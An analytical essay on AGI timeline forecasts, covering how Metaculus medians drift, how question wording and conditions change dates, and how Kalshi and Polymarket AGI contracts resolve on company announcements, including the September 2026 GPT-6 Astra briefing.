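A forecaster's median date for AGI can slip by a year without any change in their view of AI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year in which it hasn't arrived already. The probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after 6.6 years. In January 2026, this forecaster's median is August 2032. If 2026 passes without AGI, the same calculation in January 2027 gives August 2033.

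Under a constant yearly chance, then, the median slips one year per year. Other forecasts slip faster or slower. Let S(t) be the probability that AGI has not arrived by date t. The median m, as seen from t, is the date at which that probability has halved, so S(m) = ½ S(t). Differentiating both sides gives

speed of slip = h(t) / h(m),

where h is the hazard, the chance of arrival per year given that AGI hasn't arrived yet. Someone who expects the hazard to climb, because each generation of models brings the goal closer, has a ratio below one, and a quiet year moves their median only a little. Someone who thinks AGI will come either very soon or not for a long time has a ratio above one. For them a quiet year is bad news, and the median slips by more than a year.

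The median date for weak AGI moved from 2 May 2027, as forecast on 18 July 2025, to 23 August 2028, as forecast on 26 July 2026. That is a delay of 479 days, or almost 16 months, over a period of 373 days. Under the constant-chance benchmark, the median moves one day later for each day that passes, which accounts for about three-quarters of the delay. The other three and a half months appear to reflect growing pessimism about how soon weak AGI will arrive.

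That benchmark is too lenient for the July 2025 forecast, which put much of its probability on the near future. It gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify before 28 December 2025 and another 25% by May 2027. By late July 2026, about 36% of its probability was on dates that had already passed. If forecasters had only removed that part and scaled up the rest, the median would have moved 20 to 26 months later, to the first half of 2029, depending on how the probability is spread between the quartiles. The actual move was smaller, so on balance forecasters seem to have revised toward an earlier arrival that year, even though the median date moved later.

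The calculation is rough because it treats the crowd as one person and assumes that everybody accepted that no system had qualified. Some may not have, because Metaculus can settle the question retroactively.

The contrast is larger on the general AI question, whose median moved only three months later between August 2025 and July 2026, from July to October 2032. If forecasters had ruled out the year that had passed and changed nothing else, the median would have moved to the second half of 2033 or the first half of 2034. They had therefore become noticeably more confident of an early arrival, even though the median date was later.

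### Whether anyone could have predicted the next move

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI before 2030 a 40% chance and is waiting for a new model's test results. They think the results are equally likely to move them to 60% or to 30%. Those average to 45%, so they already have grounds to give that number. After changing to 45%, they still expect to revise, but they can't say in which direction. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, or p(now) = E[p(later)].

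This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, which predictably moves later with each year that passes without AGI. The chance that AGI does arrive, ending the delays, balances them. A steady drift later therefore isn't a sign of irrationality, but a steady drift *earlier* is suspicious, because the years without AGI should have pushed the date later.

The decline in 2022 and early 2023 looks like such a drift. The general median dropped by 17 years up to October 2022 and by another eight or nine in the following months. Someone who had seen the first drop and bet on a second would have won. People on LessWrong have a slogan that anyone who is going to update should update all the way. The commenter who had been waiting for public access answered that the evidence had come in stages, so forecasters were responding to something new each time. That is a fair defense,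 because a rational forecaster can be surprised twice in the same direction, and two surprises are too few to tell bad luck from slow updating.

The third drop that some people expected did not happen. The plot on LessWrong included a straight line through the general AI series, in which the forecast date moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. If that trend continued, forecasters would supposedly be predicting on 9 October 2025 that AGI would arrive that same day. Fitting the line only to data since 2022 increased the rate to 16 years per calendar year and moved that date to 31 October 2023. One commenter remarked that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance. Both dates passed with the question still open, and the median had hardly moved since spring 2023.

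The later readings allow a better test, because their quartiles give a rough probability for a fixed event. Spreading the probability evenly between quartiles, the chance of general AI before 2030 was:

- 39% in the undated copy from about 2024
- 48% in February 2025
- 36% in August 2025
- 32% in October 2025
- 30% in June 2026
- 42% in October 2026

After about two years of swings, the forecast date is nearly back where it began. Two of the last four changes went in the same direction as the change before them, and two did not. We would expect this if revisions were unpredictable, although four comparisons could hardly reveal a subtler pattern.

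The same rule implies a limit on how much a probability should swing. If a rational forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes up to the day the answer is known add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a starting probability of 39%. The squares of the five changes above add up to 0.04, about a sixth of that, over more than a third of the time to 2030. Weekly readings would show more movement, some of it noise. For example, the weak median moved by 20 days between 28 and 30 October 2025. At the spacing of the readings used here, though, the general AI forecast has not moved more than a rational forecaster's would be expected to.

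## How the wording of a question changes its date

Two people who agree about the future of AI can give AGI dates decades apart if they answer differently worded questions. In autumn 2025, Metaculus users' median dates for milestones used as markers of AGI or its effects ranged from October 2027 to August 2073. Much of that spread reflects differences in how hard the milestones are, but some of it comes from how the criteria are put together and who answered.

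### Lists of conditions

When a question lists several conditions, it resolves only once a system has met all of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, by the end of 2028, a system has an 80% chance of passing a Turing test, a 70% chance of passing a programming exam and a 60% chance of building a model car. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34%. If any system able to build the car can also do the other two, the chance is 60%. That is the maximum, because meeting all the conditions can't be more likely than meeting the hardest one.

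The right figure is usually between the two. More computing power and better training methods help with all three tests, which raises the joint chance toward 60%. The car test also depends on robot hands and on data about physical movement, which don't help with the programming exam, and this lowers the joint chance toward 34%. A forecaster can consistently think that each condition will probably be met by 2028 but that all of them together probably won't be.

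The effect grows with the number of conditions. If a question has four independent, equally difficult conditions, the chance of meeting all four reaches 50% only when the chance of meeting each one reaches 84%, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. A forecaster who gives each condition a 50% chance by 2029 and an 84% chance by 2034 therefore has a median date of 2029 for each condition and 2034 for all four. The Metaculus rule that one unified system must meet every condition pushes the date later still, because four different systems might each pass one test years before any single system passes all four.

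### From an ability to an accepted demonstration

A question resolves only when there is evidence that a system has passed its test, so its date also includes the delay between the first system that could pass and the first shown to do so. This delay is short when a developer gains publicity from the result, as with a new mathematics benchmark. It can be very long when the test is expensive, embarrassing to fail, or of no interest to anyone with access to a good enough system.

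The weak AGI question has this problem because it requires a system to play Montezuma's Revenge. In the online discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible?*, one commenter reasoned that if OpenAI could already build a qualifying system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worth doing. Another found it funny that a text-only system might fail to qualify just because it hadn't played the game. A forecaster who agrees with them is mainly guessing at the motives of a few developers and hobbyists. Metaculus can backdate the answer to the system's announcement, which removes some of the delay, but only if somebody eventually runs the test.

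Tests also go out of date. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes the Loebner-style Turing test as the hardest of the four weak AGI conditions, because it is the only one with an opponent. The paper had to rely on an internet archive for the contest's old rules. It assumes that the condition refers to the traditional format, since the last contest, in 2019, used a different one without judges.

A question can also be unanswerable because it depends on a contest that has ended. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years after the final contest and closed in March 2025 with the answer "Ambiguous". The weak AGI question avoids this problem by accepting comparable tests, but a judge must then decide which tests are comparable.

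Forecasters then have to predict how Metaculus will rule as well as how AI will progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a system an 80% chance of meeting the weak conditions by the end of 2027 if Metaculus accepts five-minute Turing tests, and a 30% chance if it requires longer ones. If both rulings are equally likely, the forecast for 2027 is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. If a remark by an administrator lowers the chance that Metaculus will accept five-minute tests to 20%, the forecast falls to 40%. This moves the forecaster's median date from before the end of 2027 to after it, without any new information about AI.

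### One set of beliefs, three dates

The invented forecaster below has three scenarios for when an AI system will be able to do the job of a professional who works remotely. In each, robotics lags four years behind, and a public demonstration with the model car comes a year after that. The forecaster also gives a 60% chance that such AI will eventually make the world economy grow by 30% in a single year, and expects that to take ten years if it happens.

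| Scenario | Probability | Can do remote professional work | Has also built the car in public | 30% growth in a year (60% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 |
| Middle | 40% | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 |
| Slow | 30% | 2045 | 2050 | 2055 |
| **Median** | | **2031** | **2036** | **2055** |

The first two medians fall in the middle scenario, because the fast scenario has a 30% probability and the fast and middle scenarios together have 70%. For the growth definition, each scenario contributes only 60% of its probability. The chance of a year that meets this definition is 18% by 2038, 42% by 2041 and 60% by 2055, so it passes 50% only in the slow scenario.

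The dates are 24 years apart, and robotics and the demonstration account for only five of those years. Most of the rest comes from a belief about economies, that there is a 40% chance the growth never happens.

### The size of the effect on real questions

The gap between the medians of the two main Metaculus questions is the usual measure of how much the harder conditions matter. It has narrowed from nearly 15 years in spring 2022 to more than five and a half in October 2025, about four and a half in June 2026, and three years and two months in October 2026. When forecasters expect faster progress, they expect the same extra difficulty to take fewer years to overcome.

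The wording now matters more, however, relative to the expected wait. In spring 2022, the median for general AI was 35 years away, 1.7 times as far as the median for the weak version, which was about 20 years away. In October 2026, the general AI median was four years away, nearly five times as far as the weak median of ten months. Confusing the two questions now leads to a smaller error in years than it did in 2022, but a much larger error in judging how urgent the matter is.

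Other Metaculus questions have forecast dates outside this range, both earlier and later. The autumn 2025 column in the table below is the fairest comparison because all its forecasts come from about the same time. Brackets give the quartiles where known.

| Milestone | Median, autumn 2025 | Latest known median |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Oct 2027 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029), Oct 2026 |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | May 2029 (Nov 2026 – Oct 2033) | same reading |
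| General AI | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036), Oct 2026 |
| Transformative AI | May 2042 (Apr 2031 – Jan 2069) | May 2040, Feb 2026 |
| World GDP 30% above its previous peak | Jan 2055 (Dec 2035 – 2123) | Oct 2059 (Aug 2038 – 2134), Feb 2026 |
| World energy use 30% above its previous peak | Aug 2073 (Apr 2038 – 2175) | same reading |

**Turing tests.** The second row is Matthew Barnett's question with expert judges, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The general AI question includes a two-hour Turing test of roughly similar difficulty, along with the car and the two exams. Its median in October 2025 was four years later than Barnett's, which suggests that forecasters expected the other conditions, presumably mainly the car, to delay it by about that long.

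The four-year figure is shaky, though, because few people update their forecasts on Barnett's question, the smaller of the two. A copy of its Metaculus page from about February 2025 shows a median of December 2028 from 171 forecasters. By October that year it had 175 forecasters and its median date was only five months later, while the general AI median had moved by more than three years. Old forecasts on Barnett's question may therefore account for part of the gap between the two medians.

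Probabilities for a fixed deadline make the comparison easier. In October 2025, the chance of an AI meeting the test before 2030 was:

- 85% for the Turing test in the bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, according to Barnett's question on it
- about 54% for the test with expert judges, spreading the probability evenly between quartiles
- about 32% for the general AI question, on the same assumption
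- 13% for turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months

The first two are both two-hour Turing tests, but their forecasts are 31 points apart. The requirement for expert judges explains some of the gap. Demonstration delay probably explains some too, because two people with a public bet have a reason to make sure their test takes place, while nobody is committed to holding the other one. The last test is also prone to delay, because somebody has to risk $100,000 to run it.

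**Economic growth.** Definitions based on economic effects give much later dates. The background to Metaculus' *AGI before or after GWP growth rate of 25* cites the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who defines transformative AI as software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution, which raised growth in world output from about 0.1% to about 1% a year. In an older reading of Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), the median was November 2039, and 11.7% of the probability fell after 2100.

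Anyone can settle Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) from economic statistics, without any judgment about AI. The growth doesn't even have to come from AI. The median is late mainly because many forecasters doubt that AGI would produce such growth. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave only a 58% chance of a year with 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. Forecasts on the general AI question implied about a 64% chance of AGI before 2040. Multiplying the two gives a 37% chance of AGI before 2040 followed by such a year within 15 years. AI that arrives later can add a few percentage points by 2055, but probably not enough to reach 50%.

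Even so, the growth forecasts don't fit together well. Copies on Longterm Wiki show that on 26 February 2026, the median forecast for the first 25% jump in world GDP was 4.07 years after AGI. Adding that to the general AI median of the time gives spring 2037, 22 years before the median for a 30% jump. Medians don't strictly add up, and the forecasters who estimated the interval may have assumed that the jump would happen. But Metaculus also has a question on average annual world growth five years after AGI, and its median in October 2026 was just 7.41%. Only 35 people had answered it, compared with 66 for the interval and 114 for the 30% jump, so these are probably the views of different small groups.

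**Automation.** Definitions based on jobs also push the date back. On the same October 2026 page, the median forecast for the share of Americans in work five years after AGI was 39.7%, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. The 28 forecasters would presumably give a date well over five years later if AGI meant automating nearly all work. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for AI that can do all tasks and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026).

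Small groups can disagree a great deal about identical wording, so a gap between two questions may not come from the wording. Forecasts of 30% world economic growth in a single year show how large such differences can be. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, about a wager by the economist Bryan Caplan, implied a 16% chance of such a year before 2043 when 37 people had answered it in December 2024. The GDP date question on the same site implied about 34% in October 2025. The probability on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year* was 45% in July 2025. The readings are months apart, but views on world growth in the 2030s are unlikely to have changed that much in between.

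Differences between crowds can therefore account for up to about 30 percentage points on these questions, which have few forecasters. They matter less for the gap between the weak and general AI questions, which each have about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters, many of whom have presumably answered both.

### Whether forecasters read the conditions

A common objection is that forecasters ignore the resolution criteria and instead read a title about general AI and enter the date when they expect AGI. If so, the details about Ferraris and Atari games make little difference to the forecast and shouldn't be used to interpret it.

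Some evidence supports this. In October 2025, none of the top "key factors" on Anthony's weak AGI question concerned any of the four tests. The question on the Loebner silver medal gives more direct evidence. The contest had been defunct for two years when the question opened, yet the community median for the award was July 2031, with 0.5% of the probability after 2100. Anyone who had looked up the contest should have put most of their probability on "never". But only five people made forecasts, and they may have expected someone to revive the contest.

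The three-year gap between the weak and general medians is limited evidence that forecasters read the conditions. One of the two titles includes the word "weakly", so people who read only the titles would also put the dates in this order.

Questions whose titles sound harder than their tests give better evidence of whether forecasters go by the title or the test. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 96% chance before 2040, compared with about 64% for general AI. Parity sounds at least as demanding as general AI, but its test is an exam in which the machine competes with graduate students, and it needs no robot. Forecasters who went by the titles would have had little reason to rate parity so much more likely.

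In the first half of 2026, the two main medians moved in opposite directions. They should have moved together if everyone were simply entering a date for AGI, so this also suggests that forecasters respond to the wording of each question. Some traders cite the conditions when they bet. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was put off by the Montezuma's Revenge condition.

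At least some forecasters read the conditions, and others probably don't. Metaculus gives careful readers no extra weight. Nobody knows the proportions, and they can't be worked out from the published number. In October 2026, the general AI question implied a 42% chance before 2030. Every forecaster might have read the conditions and believed 42%, or half the weight might have belonged to careful readers at 24% and half to people at 60% who were thinking of AGI in general.

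The date is therefore a blend of two forecasts, one of when AI will pass the written test and one of when AGI as people loosely imagine it will arrive. It still roughly indicates when informed amateurs expect very capable AI, but it is a poor basis for finer conclusions, such as subtracting the weak AGI date from the general one to estimate how long robotics will take. Forecasts should follow the written test more closely as resolution approaches, because forecasters who ignore its conditions could soon lose points. The weak AGI date is now less than a year away, so it probably depends more on the question's exact conditions than it did in 2020.

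For a person with a particular decision to make, the most useful question is one about the change that would affect it. In a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about one forecasting group's dates, a reader concerned about existential risk pointed out that a catastrophe could occur before any system met the chosen definition of AGI. The reader also noted that economic effects will probably lag behind the most advanced abilities, and suggested forecasting the loss of human control directly. The reader called the energy question "particularly clean", but its median of 2073 would be a dangerous guide for someone worried about the most advanced systems, because those systems could exist for decades before energy use jumped.

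### The case for vaguer questions

Other critics have the opposite complaint, that precise conditions are a mistake because a list of tests drawn up in 2020 can stop measuring anything people care about. They would prefer to ask when AGI will arrive and let a sensible person decide when it has.

Some traders seem to share this worry. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether the system that resolves the general AI question will really be a general AI. In April 2026 it stood at 76% for "too weak". The market's creator will decide, based partly on whether any fundamental limitation keeps the system from running a company or developing new medicines. With only seven traders, the 76% means little as a probability, but the concern is reasonable, since a system could pass two exams and a Turing test, build one car and still be useless for long projects.

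Someone eventually has to write criteria for a vague question, but by then people have already made forecasts based on whatever they took AGI to mean. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* opened with a broad description of an AI that can reason, plan and learn from experience. In November 2025 a moderator added that a "no" would follow the outcome of another market, while for a "yes" they would "dig into the nitty gritty". The creator of the companion market, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, had deleted their account, and traders there discussed whether to adopt the criteria of a Turing-test market instead.

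Vague wording also drives away some of the most useful forecasters. The weak AGI market on Manifold required agreement by "industry experts", and one trader who wanted to bet refused, saying such experts are biased. The remaining traders have to guess what the judge will think. Two traders with the same view of AI can therefore disagree about the price, and the result doesn't show which of them understood AI better.

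Vague wording has the advantage of not becoming obsolete. A precise question can also last longer if it specifies the ability required but allows different tests of it. The weak AGI question does this when it allows any Winograd-style collection "comparable" to the one it names. A robotics condition could likewise allow any assembly task of a stated length and difficulty instead of naming a 1979 racing car. The judge would still have some discretion over whether a test was equivalent, but much less than in deciding whether a machine is intelligent.

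## What prediction markets on AGI pay out for

The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out when a company announces that it has achieved AGI. Nobody has to test the system, and the announcement doesn't have to be true. The prices are therefore forecasts of what companies will say, and in mid-2026 they implied much earlier dates than most forecasts of AGI itself. Manifold's play-money markets are about AGI itself, but one user of the site usually judges whether it has arrived.

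### The rules

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of the contract on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that resells Kalshi's contracts. OpenAI is the only source for the outcome. The one-sentence rule doesn't define AGI or say what counts as an announcement. A post on the company's website would presumably be enough, but an executive's remark in an interview might not be.

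Kalshi also has a contract on whether any company will announce AGI, with a much more detailed rule. According to the text reproduced in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Describing a system as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" isn't enough. A private company qualifies only if at least two of the business news sources on Kalshi's list have covered its finances or profile. This prevents a trader from registering a company and announcing AGI to win the bet, but it may not prevent an obscure publicly traded company from doing much the same. Kalshi can verify the outcome using statements from the company, SEC filings or reports from any of 19 news organizations.

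Kalshi bars anyone with important non-public information from trading this contract. The ban matters more here than it would for a question about when AI will pass an exam, because a handful of executives decide whether and when to make an announcement. If everyone obeys the ban, the price won't reflect what the best-informed people know.

Polymarket's contract covers only OpenAI and has a deadline of 31 December 2026. Struct, a website that displays Polymarket trades, shows the full rule, which accepts an announcement by OpenAI "or an official representative of the company", so one executive's announcement could be enough. Official information from OpenAI is the main source, but Polymarket will also use "a consensus of credible reporting".

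Polymarket uses an outside system, UMA's optimistic oracle, to decide the outcome, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. An approved user proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a short period. If the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's cryptocurrency vote on it. Those voters may also hold contracts whose payout depends on the vote.

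On Manifold, the user who wrote a question normally settles it, though the site's moderators can step in. The criteria for AGI therefore vary by author, from conditions copied from Metaculus to loose descriptions.

### Prices and the money behind them

The table below gives the price of a "Yes" contract as a percentage. The March prices for "any company" come from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), and the other prices come from Solflare and Struct.

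| Announcement before | OpenAI, Kalshi, 3 Apr 2026 | OpenAI, Polymarket, 11 Jun 2026 | Any company, Kalshi, 28 Mar 2026 | Any company, Kalshi, 8 Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 15% | about 12% | – | – |
| January 2028 | 26% | – | – | – |
| April 2028 | – | – | 51% | – |
| July 2028 | – | – | 48% | – |
| January 2029 | – | – | 56% | 64% |
| January 2030 | 44% | – | 57% | 71% |
| January 2031 | – | – | 62% | 73% |

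Two of the March prices are inconsistent as forecasts. The contract for an announcement before April 2028 stood at 51% and the one for before July 2028 at 48%, although any announcement before April is also before July. Buying "Yes" for July at 48 cents and "No" for April at 49 cents would have cost 97 cents and returned at least a dollar. The guaranteed three cents is a poor return on money tied up for two years, and fees would have taken some of it, so it isn't surprising that nobody had corrected the prices. Differences of a few points between these contracts therefore carry no information.

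The sums involved are small. By 11 June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged $78,000 on the Polymarket contract, an average of about $155 each. This overstates the money at stake, because volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. Standing offers to buy or sell totaled $9,139. The 25 most recent entries in the trading record covered six days and totaled less than $280, and the largest was $104.

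Traders put far more money into AI questions that will be answered soon. The Information, a technology news site, reported in late 2025 that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* reported that traders exchanged about $20 million on AI markets in August 2025. The article describes a day trader who bet $4,500 that Google would have the best model that month. His bet was worth about half of everything on offer in Polymarket's AGI contract the following June.

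Interest in the AGI contract had also fallen since the previous year. According to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025*, an earlier contract with the same rule and a December 2025 deadline attracted 1,000 traders and $358,000 in trading volume. Its "Yes" contracts ended up trading at a tenth of a cent.

The price for an announcement in 2026 hardly moved in the first half of the year. In late 2025, The Information found prices of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket, and the Polymarket price was still about 12% in June. A contract with a fixed deadline should lose value as time runs out. If traders had started the year at 13% and thought an announcement equally likely in any month, the price should have fallen to between 7% and 8% by 11 June.

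Part of the explanation is probably that traders had come to think an announcement more likely. The price on any company making one before 2030 rose from 57% in late March to 71% in early June. Another part is probably that hardly anyone was paying attention to a contract that traded less than $50 a day.

### Announcements without AGI, and AGI without announcements

The chance of an announcement has two parts:

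P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI).

Traders with very different views of AI can therefore agree on a price. Suppose one trader gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030. She thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI would announce it if it arrived, and an 8% chance of a false or premature announcement if it didn't. Her probability of an announcement is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 44%, the April price on Kalshi. Another trader gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by then, but thinks there is a 40% chance of a false or premature announcement if it doesn't. His probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, which is also 44%. They would have no reason to trade with each other, and nobody could tell from the price which of them was typical.

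Metaculus forecasts give some idea of how large the second part might be. In June 2026, they implied about a 30% chance that a system would meet the conditions of the general AI question before 2030, and about 60% for the weak AGI question. Kalshi's price implied a 71% chance that a company would announce AGI before 2030. If Kalshi's traders agreed with the 30% figure and were certain that a company with such a system would announce it, they must have thought an announcement was at least 59% likely even if no such system existed, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.59 is about 0.71.

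There are good reasons to expect a company to announce AGI before any system meets Metaculus's criteria, although Kalshi's traders may simply have been more optimistic about AI than Metaculus users. A company can announce AGI without its system building a model car or playing an Atari game, and it can choose whichever definition its product meets. The contract on any company also requires only one of many companies to make the claim. If 30 qualifying companies each had an independent 3% chance of claiming AGI before 2030, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%.

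In spring 2026, prices implied a 57% chance that at least one company would announce AGI before 2030 and a 44% chance that OpenAI would. The 13-point gap is the chance that another company announces AGI and OpenAI doesn't. Since the chance of OpenAI making no announcement is 56%, the chance that another company makes one in that case is slightly less than one in four. That seems low for every other AI company in the world combined. The stricter wording of the contract on any company may explain part of it, because a vague statement by OpenAI might satisfy the OpenAI contract but not the stricter one.

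AGI could also arrive without the OpenAI contracts paying out. In late 2025, two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the favorite to develop AGI first. If it did, and OpenAI made no claim of its own by the deadline, people who had bet on OpenAI because they expected AGI soon would lose their money. People who had correctly predicted OpenAI's technology would also lose if the company didn't call it AGI by the deadline.

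Manifold's dates are much later than the real-money ones. According to The Information, its traders thought AGI equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Metaculus' median for general AI was in 2033 at about that time, and the March prices for any company announcing AGI passed 50% around the middle of 2028. The eight years between 2028 and 2036 are a rough measure of how much forecasts differ when the question is about AGI itself rather than a company's announcement of it.

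The smaller gap between Manifold and Metaculus is harder to interpret, since both the wording and the forecasters differ. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general AI question allows a cleaner comparison because its traders bet on the same four tests. A difference from the Metaculus date would then mostly come from who is forecasting and how the site rewards them.

### What a company gains by announcing

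An AI company that claims to have achieved AGI gets publicity, which helps it attract customers, investors and staff. It also risks ridicule if the product disappoints, lawsuits if investors can show that it misled them, and more attention from regulators. A small company has less reputation to lose, so it may be more willing than a market leader to make the claim.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to give it an unusual extra reason to care what counted as AGI. OpenAI paid Microsoft, a very large early investor, a share of its revenue, and the payments were due to end once OpenAI reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter article, cites press reports that the companies' 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. An October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify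 any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

These terms gave OpenAI a financial motive to declare AGI and Microsoft one to dispute it. A careless public remark by an OpenAI executive that the company had reached AGI might have started a legal argument over billions of dollars.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the agreement so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Announcing AGI no longer saves OpenAI money, but it also no longer risks a fight with Microsoft over the payments. The change could make the markets more or less likely to pay out, because OpenAI has less reason to prepare a formal declaration but risks less by making a casual one.

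At a press briefing in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Brockman, said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches notes that the briefing took place 129 days after the amendment and suggests that the money explains the change of tone. The money may well have helped, but OpenAI was also presenting its most capable model so far, which is enough to explain why he seemed triumphant.

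Personal taste also affects whether a company announces AGI. A few days before the briefing, a podcast host asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how he felt about AGI. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, Altman called it "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. A chief executive who thinks this may never approve a formal announcement, however good the models become.

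### September 2026

The briefing was for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman closed it by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He also predicted that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ynet's Hebrew report *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* adds that someone asked him directly whether he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. In Tech Trenches' English version, he answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

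A few days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, congratulated OpenAI in a post on X and wrote "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the post.

Huang's post made more headlines than Brockman's remarks but is a much weaker basis for settling any of the contracts. The OpenAI contracts require an announcement from OpenAI, which Huang doesn't represent. Kalshi's contract on any company requires a company to announce that it has achieved AGI *itself*, and Huang credited a customer. The post fits that contract better in other respects, since Huang ran Nvidia and Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, covered the post for Fox Business, which is on Kalshi's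 list of sources.

Without that requirement, a supplier's congratulations would count, and the contract would measure suppliers' enthusiasm. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so it gains from excitement about AGI without having to defend a product of its own. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such declaration in 2026 and that the earlier one cited the popularity of AI agents. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* likewise treats the post as a sales pitch.

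Whether Brockman's remarks count depends on the contract. They probably don't under Kalshi's rule for any company. "We're there" isn't an explicit statement that OpenAI has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, though it comes close, since he was answering a question about whether it had. Unless some company made a plainer claim later in the month, the Kalshi contract with a deadline of 1 October 2026 should have paid holders of "No". Kalshi's contract on OpenAI is worded more loosely, but only OpenAI can verify the outcome, and the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes.

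Holders of "Yes" have their best argument under Polymarket's rule. The president of OpenAI is clearly an official representative, and when asked at an official product briefing for journalists whether the company had reached AGI, he said that it had. Holders of "No" can answer that he said he was speaking "personally", and so not for the company, and that "announces" means more than giving an opinion when asked. They can also point to Altman's dismissal of the term "AGI" the same week.

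The "No" side has the somewhat better argument. Press coverage couldn't settle the question because there was no consensus. Formosa Deportiva reported that Brockman had claimed a new era of AGI, while Business Standard separated his remarks from the company's position. Polymarket users seem to have treated the question as open. On 7 September, four days after the briefing, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still advertised the odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027.

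Polymarket's contract did not depend on whether Astra is AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, is close to that definition, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval score for Astra in the launch materials. OpenAI did report a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows. A trader who had studied these results would have learned almost nothing about whether the contract would pay out. If Brockman had left out "for me personally" and said that OpenAI had achieved AGI, "Yes" holders would probably have been paid, even with no change in the model or its scores.

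## When a market price is not a probability

Reading the price of an AGI contract as a probability relies on three assumptions: traders who think the price is wrong can expect to profit by correcting it, they have enough money to keep trading until it is right, and a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not AGI arrives, so only the odds affect what they will pay. These assumptions are nearly true for a contract on next week's football game. All three are less realistic for AGI contracts, because these can run for years and concern an event that might change what money can buy.

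### The cost of waiting

Suppose a trader is certain that no company will announce AGI in the next three years, and "Yes" costs 8 cents. She can buy "No" for 92 cents and will receive $1 at the end of the three years. But if she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, her 92 cents would grow to more than $1.03 in that time. She does better by not trading, even though she knows the price of "Yes" is eight cents too high.

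At 4% annual interest, a three-year bet on "No" breaks even with interest when "No" costs 1/1.04³ = 88.9 cents, which corresponds to a "Yes" price of about 11 cents. If "Yes" trades below that, even a trader who is certain of "No" would earn more from interest. In general, the threshold is 1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T* for an interest rate *r* and a wait of *T* years. At 4%, it is about 4 cents for one year and 18 cents for five. A trader who expects to earn 7% a year on shares has a three-year threshold of 18 cents.

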